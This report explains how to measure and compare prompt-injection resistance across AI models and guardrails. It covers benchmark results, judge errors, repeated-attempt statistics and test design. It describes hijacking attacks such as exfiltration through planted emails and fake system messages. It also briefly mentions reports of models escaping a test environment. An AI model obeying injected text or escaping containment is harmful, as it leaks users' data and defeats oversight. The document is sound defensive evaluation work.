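A few comparisons already isolate the effect of one variable. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) tested 16 models from three providers on loan applications, with attacks in five places, both with and without tags that mark untrusted content. In Cisco's study, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%. When Gray Swan replayed its contest attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. Reasoning helped against both kinds of attack, but much more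 in Cisco's study. Gray Swan had turned reasoning off for most of the models in its contest, so customers who leave it on may be safer than the contest results suggest.

### Which orderings hold

The next table shows how the main tests worked. It leaves out CAISI's 2025 experiment with Claude because that experiment covered only one model.

| Test | What the attacker had | Size | Judge | Providers' optional guardrails |
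|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | The conversation, the target action and the agent's response | 271,588 attempts on 13 models | Fixed rules for the action, a language model for concealment | Off |
| CAISI, July 2026 | 31 public attacks, then software that tailored attacks to each model | 12 combinations of goal and place, then five searches per model for one of them | Whether the agent partly or fully did the attacker's task | On for American models |
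| Conley and Chang | The model's answers, in the multi-turn test only | 2,006 prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks per model | Cisco's own labelling process | Off |
| PromptArmor | Attacks generated from real cases and placed in office tasks | Apparently 210 runs per model | Fixed rules | The leaderboard lists models only |

Absolute rates measured under one protocol don't apply to another. Participants in Gray Swan's contest succeeded in about 3% of attempts, while PromptArmor's attacks succeeded in 35% of cases across its first 21 models. Alice reports an average failure rate of 75% for eight models in 147 office scenarios, but its attacks also include requests that expand a task's scope.

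Model rankings are somewhat more consistent across tests. Claude models resisted attacks best in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, in the replays that followed, and in an earlier contest on the same platform, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. Attack success rates in the earlier contest ranged from 1.5% to 6.7%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. But Gray Swan ran both contests, so they are not fully independent. In FrontierBreach, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks behind two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra, though only Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over it is larger than the two models' combined margins of error.

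DeepSeek's models have done poorly in every indirect-injection comparison that published a result for them. Participants in the 2025 contest beat DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where it was tested, and attacks succeeded about half the time on both DeepSeek models in FrontierBreach. These results don't show that Chinese models in general do poorly or that American models are safe. Attacks in the 2025 contest succeeded most often against a Google model, and the two worst models in FrontierBreach, Grok 4.5 and Reflection's Beam, are both American. The results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an American one, are too close to rank one above the other.

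A provider's name is a weak guide to how well a model resists prompt injection, because models from the same provider differ so much. Google went from last place in the 2025 contest to first in FrontierBreach within about a year. In FrontierBreach, the attack success rate fell from 33% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 8% on GPT-6 Astra, and from 91% on xAI's Grok 4.5 to 33% on Grok 4.7. But attacks succeeded more often on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (50%) than on the older Kimi K3 (31%), so a company that upgraded without testing could have made its agent easier to hijack.

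Jailbreak results are an especially poor substitute for injection results. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate for multi-turn attacks in Cisco's study, slightly below Claude Opus 4.5, but when Gray Swan replayed injection attacks, the Nova models were among the more vulnerable and Opus 4.5 was the most resistant. Against Gemini 3 Pro, 73% of Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded but only 16% of the replayed injections did, less than half the injection rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusing a user's dangerous request and ignoring an instruction in a document seem to be largely separate abilities.

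Greater general ability doesn't guarantee resistance to prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with models' scores on a test of difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship, which could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often.

### Bare models and the products customers buy

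None of these comparisons measures how well Prompt Shields, Model Armor or Bedrock Guardrails would protect a customer. Gray Swan and Cisco tested models without filters, and some benchmarks isolate the model even further. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) introduces b3, a benchmark built on 194,331 attacks. b3 freezes an agent when its model has to respond to an attack and tests only that response. Lakera, a security company that helped develop b3, explains in *The Backbone Breaker Benchmark* that this leaves out the surrounding software so that testers can compare models directly.

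This is a sensible way to choose the model inside an agent, but a guardrail can change how the models rank, as it did for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's stronger coding test. It can also greatly change how often attacks succeed. The rate in the headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* applies to a product without its main protection.

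As the email contest showed, a buyer can't correct for the missing guardrail by multiplying a model's attack success rate by a detector's evasion rate. Participants in Gray Swan's contest had no detector to avoid, so many of them used openly suspicious text, such as fake system messages, which a good detector might catch. They would have written different attacks if a detector had been in place.

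Bare-model tests also leave out false alarms, such as a detector blocking a harmless bank statement in a loan application.

Gray Swan has begun to test agents in a form closer to what customers use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes its three-week public bug bounty for indirect injection against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Reflection is sponsoring the bounty with other AI developers and has entered Beam. Unlike most bounties, this one could produce success rates for several providers' production agents if Gray Swan records every attempt, as it did in its earlier contest.

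## When two attack success rates can be compared

A buyer who has read a few system cards and leaderboards will want to compare the attack success rates they report. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, sets out when that is reasonable. Its running example is jailbreaking, but the argument applies to prompt injection with few changes.

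### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people compare attack success rates that measure different things. They use an example similar to this one. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because they measure survival over different periods.

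An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, based on a limited number of trials. The tester defines that probability by choosing what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, the conditions of the attack, and how to combine several attempts at the same goal.

| Choice | In a jailbreak test | In an injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The model gives help that the provider forbids | The assistant tries to forward the document, or actually delivers it |
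| Goals | A collection of harmful requests | A collection of scenarios |
| Conditions | The attacker's access and attack budget | The same, plus which guardrails are on and what the assistant may do |
| Combining attempts | One response per request, or the best of many | Share of attempts that succeed, or share of scenarios with at least one success |

Two attack success rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and both tests measure those quantities accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these requirements conceptual coherence and measurement validity. OpenAI's 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's 56.87% for Claude Fable 5.1 fail the first requirement because the companies used different kinds of injection under different conditions.

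Comparing attack success rates across different kinds of goal is often misleading. If a model gives in to more requests about crime than about adult content, the crime requests may just have been easier. Similarly, Anthropic's rates of 2.64% for browsing and 56.87% for coding don't by themselves show that Fable 5.1 is safer in a browser.

Giving two systems the same test does not always make their attack success rates comparable. According to NIST, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in CAISI's hijacking experiment resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but it was less resistant to new attacks that testers wrote for it. Both versions had faced the same older attacks, but success rates on those attacks no longer reflected what a real attacker could do. Tests with different attack texts can give comparable rates if they estimate the same quantity, such as how often an attacker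 with 100 attempts succeeds after tailoring the text to each system.

The contents of a test can also cause measurement errors. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published jailbreak test and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. In injection tests, the fault is more often in the software that runs the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a benchmark that added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

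Software can also fail to deliver the attack. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 attack texts never reached the place where the agent would read them. The benchmark still counted them as attacks the agent had faced. None of these faults produces an obviously wrong number, and a reader can seldom correct for them unless the tester publishes a record of every attempt.

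### One attempt and many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

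Chouldechova and colleagues show how unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. But they generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and one with the older method. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% against a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, by sending each request 50 times at a setting that makes responses more random.

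The formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard, which is rarely true. Take two hypothetical email assistants. On assistant A, an attack has a 5% chance of success in every scenario. On assistant B, attacks always succeed in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest.

| Attempts per scenario | A: share of scenarios with a success | B: share of scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
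| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |

A test with one attempt per scenario would rate A and B as equally secure, but B is much safer against a persistent attacker. B's owner may also be able to find the few scenarios that always fail and remove the relevant permissions, whereas A has no particular weak spot to fix. But an attacker who already knows B's weak scenarios will succeed on the first try.

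Most real systems fall somewhere between A and B. To get the rate for k attempts, a tester has to apply the formula to each scenario separately and then average the results. Applying it once to the average rate gives the highest possible answer for independent attempts, and it can be far too high. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way to 17.8% of single attempts when it operated a computer through its screen. If every scenario had been equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded in 86% of them within ten attempts and in practically all of them within 200. The figure that VentureBeat reports for 200 attempts is 78.6%, which would fit 11 of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic used in its later test. The other three were apparently much harder. (An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are stronger than earlier ones.)

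The ranking of two systems by attack success rate can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal between two jailbreak methods tested against GPT-4.1-mini. One method was less successful than the other with a single attempt but more successful by 15 attempts. The same arithmetic applies when one attacker faces two models, so their ranking can reverse too.

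Feng and colleagues also show how to predict the results of a long attack from a shorter one. They estimate how the chance of success varies across goals, which determines how fast the overall success rate rises with more attempts. Their method used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The prediction holds only for the same attacker, model and judge, and for attempts that don't build on each other.

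A tester can calculate the rate for fewer attempts than the test included without such a model. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses a standard calculation of how often k recorded attempts chosen at random would include at least one success. If 5 of 100 attempts in a scenario succeeded, ten chosen at random would include at least one success 42% of the time. Averaging these figures over all scenarios gives a rate that a buyer can compare with someone else's ten-attempt rate.

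However, the attempts have to differ in some way. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a fault in part of its own jailbreak experiment: the software sent the same text a hundred times to a model set to respond as predictably as possible, so the hundred attempts amounted to little more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking how many different responses the attempts produced, which takes one line of code.

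### What repeated attempts do to a guardrail's benefit

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) report a simulation that seems to show a persistent attacker cancelling out a guardrail's protection. They first measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, obeyed attacks from six families, with and without a protective instruction in its prompt. They then simulated 13 tasks, using those rates in place of the model. The simulated attacker knew which family worked best.

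| Attempts | Attack success rate without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 82.7% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The guardrail made almost no difference after ten attempts, but it had made little difference to begin with. In the measurements behind the simulation, 20 of 144 attacks succeeded without the guardrail and 18 of 144 with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The measurements also covered only one task type, with 24 samples for each combination of attack family and guardrail setting, and Aljumaily and colleagues did not keep the raw samples. The simulation therefore illustrates the formula well but is weak evidence about guardrails in general.

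When a guardrail halves an attack's chance of success per attempt, its benefit over ten attempts depends on the starting rate. If it cuts the rate from 50% to 25%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts falls only from 99.9% to 94%. If it cuts the rate from 2% to 1%, the ten-attempt chance falls from 18% to 10%, so the guardrail still nearly halves it.

Differences between scenarios can also preserve a guardrail's benefit when an attacker makes repeated attempts. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the 13 tasks with real models, including the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Without a guardrail, the best attack family always succeeded against that model. With the protective instruction, it succeeded 77% of the time on the first attempt, and they calculated that ten independent attempts would raise this only to 85%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, ten attempts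 would have raised the rate to almost 100%, so the attacks seem to fail on a few tasks however often they are repeated. With only 13 tasks, though, the margin of error on the 85% runs from 62% to 100%.

### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows which attacks succeeded. In practice a judge decides, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a tester should expect to see:

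expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true attack success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. FPR is the judge's false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. (This is separate from a guardrail's false positive rate.)

In their example, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the attacks on each. Yet the expected measured success rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different mistakes on each. The figures imply that it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. A buyer would see a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable products, and learning that the judge was equally accurate on both would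 falsely reassure them.

The example is invented, but changing the judge can reverse a ranking in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak test by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, in which a rule-based judge scored the attack at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now often are in injection tests. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, the expected measured rate is about 4%, and roughly three in four of the counted successes are false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse. With an FPR of just 1%, a system that resists every injection would appear to fail at least once in 63% of scenarios after 100 independent attempts.

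*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in jailbreak tests, using 6,642 human-labelled responses. In one comparison, an attack that generates many responses looked the most successful but came last after correction for the judge's mistakes. The judges' accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On plain requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of a Llama model's responses and 58% of a Gemma model's. The title probably overstates how bad judges are overall, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded obvious refusals, which are easy to judge.

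Injection tests have an advantage here, since sending an email or changing a file leaves a record that a fixed rule can check. But a badly written rule makes mistakes too. The benchmark that Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. This rule gave an attack success rate of 21.7% on 258 recorded runs. When Shaw also checked what the agent had done with the tool, the rate was 1.2%. In terms of the formula, the original rule had an FPR of about 21%. It could count an agent as hijacked even if the agent ignored the attack and did its job, and it counted an agent that did nothing as safe.

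### Correcting for the judge's errors

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can turn the formula round:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, this gives (60 − 30) / 60 and (46 − 16) / 60, both 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The tester estimates TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of the results.

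The correction works only if the judge is better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as TPR being greater than FPR. If the two are equal, the judge labels real successes and failures as successes equally often, so its verdicts contain no information. If they are close, the correction magnifies small errors. Misjudging the FPR by two points shifts the corrected success rate by at most about three points when TPR and FPR are 60 points apart, but by up to about 20 when they are ten points apart.

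A low attack success rate is hard to measure even with a good judge. If the observed rate is 2% and the judge's estimated false positive rate is 3%, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible. The tester can conclude only that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure.

Correcting one system's attack success rate with judge error rates measured on another system is also risky. Using the first system's error rates to correct the second system above gives (46 − 30) / 60, or 27%, although the true rate is 50%. The correction widens the false gap between the two systems from 14 points to 23.

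*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 38 points for one model's answers but only 9 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates then made the better model appear worse, with apparent confidence. The same arithmetic applies when a judge scores attacks. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model separately, but this takes more labelling, so an automatic judge saves much less work.

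### How many trials are enough

Even if every outcome is judged correctly, the measured attack success rate varies by chance. If the true rate is 3%, a test of 100 independent trials will show no successes about 5% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, no successes in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no successes is three divided by the number of trials. Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 with its safeguards had no successes in 110 scenarios, so the same attacks could succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

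Telling two systems apart takes many more trials than most people expect. The table assumes the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

| True attack success rates | Independent trials needed per system |
|---|---|
| 60% and 35% | 62 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

In each of the last two rows, one system is twice as easy to attack as the other, but the lower rates need over five times as many trials. As models improve, tests have to grow just to keep telling them apart. (Running both systems on the same scenarios can reduce the number, as the next section explains.)

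Shaw calculated the figure of 62 before running the corrected benchmark, which has only 43 attacks. One of the 43 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with no guardrail, and none succeeded when Shaw added one of the guardrails. A vendor could advertise this as a 100% reduction, although the difference is a single attack. Shaw rightly considers the comparisons between guardrails on this model too small to be conclusive.

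### Why a thousand rewordings are not a thousand trials

All of these numbers depend on the trials being independent. Suppose a tester writes one email that poses as a message from the IT department and has software reword it 100 times. If the assistant has learned to distrust such messages, it will probably ignore nearly all 100 versions, and if it hasn't, many of them may work. The tester learns a lot about one trick and almost nothing about others.

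Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a test has n attacks in groups of m similar ones, it is worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (always the same). Take 440 attacks made up of 44 techniques with ten rewordings each. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth 80 independent trials, far short of the 435 needed to tell 10% from 5%. With ρ at 1, they are worth 44.

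In measurements by Aljumaily and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B followed 50% of the attacks with a claim that the document's owner required the action, but only 4% of those written as an urgent system notice. A tester who used only the urgent notice, even in a thousand versions, could have reported a rate near 4% with a small margin of error and missed an approach that works half the time. PIPETTE's developers had a similar concern about collections of attacks for training, where variety also seemed to matter more than number.

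Resending the same prompt also succeeds less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. In the simulation, the attacker succeeded at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time when drawing a fresh attack from the best family each time, but only 93.6% of the time when resending one prompt. Some prompts in a family are weaker than others, and an attacker who resends a weak one has the same low chance of success on every attempt.

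An adaptive attacker bases each attempt on the ones before it, so *Cortex* counts the whole sequence as one trial with a fixed attack budget. By that count, Anthropic's stronger coding test of Fable 5.1 had 40 trials per setting, not 8,000. Attacks succeeded in 38 scenarios without the detectors and 36 with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The success rate per attempt fell much further, but its margin of error also depends mostly on the number of scenarios.

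### When an example is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming was never meant to produce a rate. They describe such work as a kind of "existence proof" that can uncover failures nobody had thought to look for, and their argument is only about rates that someone might compare. Perplexity, for example, didn't need to know whether Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet worked 20% or 80% of the time before fixing the flaws.

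The reply does not cover a vendor that divides the successes in such a search by the attempts and publishes the percentage. People looking for examples concentrate on promising weaknesses and give up on routes that seem hopeless, so the ratio depends as much on their strategy as on the product. That is probably why Prompt Guard appeared to help the attackers in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

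## How to design a test that compares providers

A company that can't compare providers' published rates can run its own test, with the same scenarios, attacker and judge for every provider. Suppose the company behind the email assistant has narrowed its choice to two providers, A and B, each offering a model with a guardrail. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance from January 2026 that divides an evaluation into choosing objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance covers only automated benchmarks, but a comparison of guardrails also needs human attackers.

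### The decision and the attacker

The team should first write down the decision the test will inform, such as whether to run an assistant that reads outside email and can send mail on provider A or B. Asking which provider is safer is too vague, because the answer may differ between an assistant that only summarises mail and one that also sends it. The team should also decide in advance how much legitimate work it could tolerate the guardrails blocking, and the smallest difference between providers that would change its choice, which determines how many scenarios it needs. Otherwise people can pick whichever measure favours the provider they already liked.

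The next step is to describe the attacker. For the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who can send messages and calendar invitations, knows the product but not the user's task, and can make 20 attempts before someone notices. CSET warns that a red team whose tools don't match the owner's real priorities can give the owner a false sense of security.

The number of attempts can change the result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that, in the attacks on protected secrets described earlier, the strongest guardrails that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then leaked nearly everything. A test that stopped at 200 rounds would have rated them as perfect. If the company would block a sender after 20 suspicious emails, 20 attempts is a reasonable limit for the main test. But attackers can practise elsewhere, so the team should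 also test a few scenarios with many more attempts.

### Permission and safe conditions

The company can authorise an attack on its own assistant, but it also has to check the provider's terms because the model and guardrail belong to the provider.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from bypassing the company's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without its prior authorisation. Anthropic allows security testing of systems that the tester owns, but a test of the assistant involves both the tester's system and Anthropic's guardrails. The policy also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* allows customers to test their own AWS infrastructure without approval for listed services, but a team testing Claude on AWS still has to comply with Anthropic's policy.

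OpenAI's terms are harder to interpret. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards but allow model evaluation and benchmarking. Its *Safety best practices* advises developers to red-team their own applications and gives prompt injection as an example. A team that attacks its own assistant is apparently following that advice, but running attack software against the bare model may violate the usage policies. It is safer to ask OpenAI and get the answer in writing.

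A Google support page on the company's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists prompt injection among forbidden attempts to circumvent its protections. Under the policy itself (2024), Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons. Microsoft is the most permissive. Its rules for security testing encourage attempts to bypass an AI system's restrictions, as long as testers stay within their own accounts, avoid excessive automated traffic and stop once they have proved a flaw exists.

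OpenAI warns that repeated violations of its terms can lead to a whole organisation losing access, which would shut down any product that runs on OpenAI's models. The team should openly ask for a separate test account, because Anthropic forbids customers from spreading activity over several accounts to avoid detection.

Tests run through a reseller or by an outside tester can also require permission. OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, requires prior approval for any injection test. It asks for the purpose, models, techniques and timeline, and usually takes five business days to decide. Microsoft requires outside testers to have the resource owner's explicit written authorisation before testing on its Azure cloud.

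The test should use fake accounts and invented data, partly because providers may keep what the team sends. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for the same period. Google Cloud may log prompts when its classifiers detect suspicious activity.

A hijacked agent's actions may have real effects, so the test tools should be copies with no route to the company's mail server or the open internet. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

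### Scenarios from the company's own work

The team could choose 25 real tasks from users' logs, such as summarising the morning's mail, replying to suppliers and booking meetings. Combining each task with four places where an attacker can put text (an email, an attachment, a calendar invitation and a web page) and two attacker goals gives 200 scenarios.

Each attack goal needs a harmless sign that the attack succeeded. If the goal is to steal a contract, the team can write a fake contract containing a unique random string and set up a test address that it controls. The attack succeeds if the string arrives at the address. Using a different string in each scenario also shows which attack worked. The contract should look confidential, because a model might refuse to forward a contract that looks real but forward a file called "test".

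OWASP recommends pairing every attack with an automatic check of this kind, and looking for the attack's effect in the systems behind the model as well as in the model's answer. It also suggests leaving out attacks whose success the company would accept, but keeping them on file in case the company changes its mind.

Before any attack, the team should confirm that the assistant can complete each task and that planted text reaches the model. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, most of the attack texts never reached the model.

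The team also needs practice scenarios outside the 200 for developing attacks and tuning settings, as CAISI had in its hijacking experiment. Without meaning to, a team can easily let test results influence development, which makes those results less reliable. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small detector, kept four sets of texts out of training, but results on three of them influenced decisions during development. It reserved the fourth from the start and ran it once, on the finished detector, so that result is the most trustworthy.

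Providers should not see the final scenarios or attacks until the team has scored the test. Because providers may log what they receive, the team should send the unseen attacks last and write new ones for the next round.

### Three configurations of each provider

The team should test each provider as shipped, as best configured, and with the guardrail off.

| Configuration | Reason to test it |
|---|---|
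| As shipped | Some customers never change the defaults, and the documented defaults sometimes leave indirect injection unchecked |
| Best configured | A comparison at unsuitable settings penalises the provider whose product the team knows less well |
| The same application with the guardrail off | Without it, the team can't tell how much protection comes from the guardrail and how much from the model or the assistant's permissions |

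For the best configuration, each provider can recommend its own settings, as long as the guardrail blocks no more than an agreed share of harmless practice tasks. Both providers have the same limit so that the test doesn't compare one guardrail's strict setting with the other's lenient one.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) shows why a test should include a run without a guardrail. Attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 58% of the time in a simulated Slack workspace, 19% in a banking application and 0% in an office application. A vendor that tested its guardrail only in the office application could have reported perfect protection, even though there were no successful attacks for the guardrail to prevent.

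Where possible, the team then freezes the model and guardrail versions, thresholds, developer's instructions, tools, permissions and reasoning setting. It should record them all, with the date and region. Some services update without notice, so alternating between A and B over the same few days is better than testing A in March and B in April.

The log should also show that the guardrail ran on every attempt. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that Google's Vertex AI platform can skip Model Armor and still process the request when the detector is unavailable, so an ordinary answer with no warning doesn't prove that anything checked the text. Promptfoo advises treating partial or failed checks as undetermined instead of clean. The team should repeat those attempts but report how many there were, because the same outages could let attacks through in real use.

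### A fixed list, an equal budget and some expert hours

A fixed list of attacks tests every provider with identical texts, and the team can easily rerun it after an update. The list should include attacks that have beaten the most resistant models, because CAISI and its partners found that these are the most likely to work on other models. It should also draw on attacks developed against several providers' models, because a list made mostly from attacks on one provider's model would put that provider at a disadvantage.

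In the adaptive part of the test, the attack texts can differ between providers, but the effort stays equal. The team runs the same attacking software against each provider, with the same practice time, the same feedback and 20 attempts per scenario. If A's service reveals the model's reasoning and B's doesn't, the team should hide A's reasoning from the attacking software unless real attackers could see it. The software may keep a record of what worked against A while attacking A, but the team should clear that record before testing B. The team should also record the attempt at which each scenario first broke, so that it can report results for smaller budgets of attempts.

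A low success rate may just mean that the attacker was weak. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent, a guardrail that works outside the model, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The paper acknowledges that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. If the team's adaptive attacker does no better than the fixed list against the unguarded assistant, the team should improve the attacker before testing any guardrail.

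Finally, experts should spend equal time attacking each provider, perhaps 20 hours each. usd argues that tools are useful for groundwork, but people are better at finding attacks that depend on context, such as a fake invoice that matches how the company really pays its suppliers. Experts learn as they go, so half of them should start with A and half with B. Their successful attacks show what can go wrong but shouldn't count toward the attack success rate. The team can add the texts used in those attacks to the fixed list for the next test.

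### Judging by recorded actions

Where possible, the judge should be a fixed rule applied to the log of the assistant's actions. The team can record separately whether the guardrail flagged the text, whether the model attempted the attacker's action, and whether the action was carried out.

In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) tested six small open models in one agent. Depending on the model, the agent acted on hidden instructions in zero to six of 12 attempts, but no message left the simulated company because the software around the model allowed only internal addresses. For that agent, the choice of model made no difference to whether data left the company. A company whose assistant has to write to outsiders couldn't use the same rule, so the differences between the models would matter a lot.

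A rule can also be too narrow. One of Mikhalev's models never wrote to an outside address but sent 17 emails to colleagues nobody had named. A judge that checked only for emails to outside addresses would have missed them, even though sending a salary list to the wrong colleague is a leak. The log should include every action that the user didn't ask for.

People should then read every success the judge counted and a random selection of failures, without knowing which provider each result came from. They should check enough results from each provider to estimate the judge's errors separately for each one.

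### The cost of the guardrail

The team has to measure how well the assistant handles harmless tasks as carefully as how well it resists attacks, because an assistant that does nothing can't be hijacked. The test needs ordinary tasks from the same logs, including some with emails that contain legitimate instructions or discuss security. For each task, the team should record whether the guardrail blocked it, whether the assistant completed it, how long it took and what it cost.

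*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured all of these for 66 set-ups of the same agent in AgentDojo, using 13 guardrails alone and in combination. Four of the set-ups show how much information the other measures add to the attack success rate.

| Guardrails | Attack success rate, fixed attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Average time per harmless task | Tokens used, relative to no guardrail |
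|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 15 seconds | 1.0 |
| Markers around untrusted text, and a limit on which tools are available | 0.4% | 77.5% | 23 seconds | 0.6 |
| A check on each tool call, and removal of commands from tool results | 0.0% | 50.0% | 935 seconds | 3.0 |
| Four guardrails together | 0.0% | 5.0% | 11 seconds | About 3 |

A buyer who looked only at attack results would choose one of the last two, which are almost unusable. With the stack of four, the assistant completed two of 40 harmless tasks. It was also faster than with no guardrail, probably because the stack stopped most tasks early, so the team should measure delay on tasks that the assistant completes. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each set-up, 8.0% succeeded against both the pair in the second row and the stack of four, so the extra guardrails gave no more protection against these attacks.

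The stack of four guardrails failed 38 tasks, and Chen and colleagues attribute 30 of those failures to guardrails interfering with one another. For example, one guardrail might reword a text, and a later one would then block the action because it found no match for the original wording. A team that plans to combine A's detector with its own safeguards therefore has to test the combination.

Yin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they attacked seven guardrails with PISmith. No guardrail both withstood the attacks and kept the system useful.

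Delay can rule out a guardrail that does well on every other measure. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a guardrail that raised the share of attacks detected from 25.0% to 94.5% and blocked only one harmless input. But the median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each accepted request needed three model calls in a row. That delay might be acceptable for an assistant that sorts mail overnight, but few people would wait 14 seconds for every reply.

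A vendor's latency figure may not apply to the customer's servers. The same version of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* took a median of 14.3 milliseconds in one configuration and 32.75 in another, so the team should time the guardrail in its own system.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the team has run its 200 scenarios against each provider's best configuration, with 20 adaptive attempts per scenario. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. The attacker broke 40 scenarios with provider A and 26 with provider B, including 18 that were broken with both.

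| | B broken | B held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| A held | 8 | 152 | 160 |
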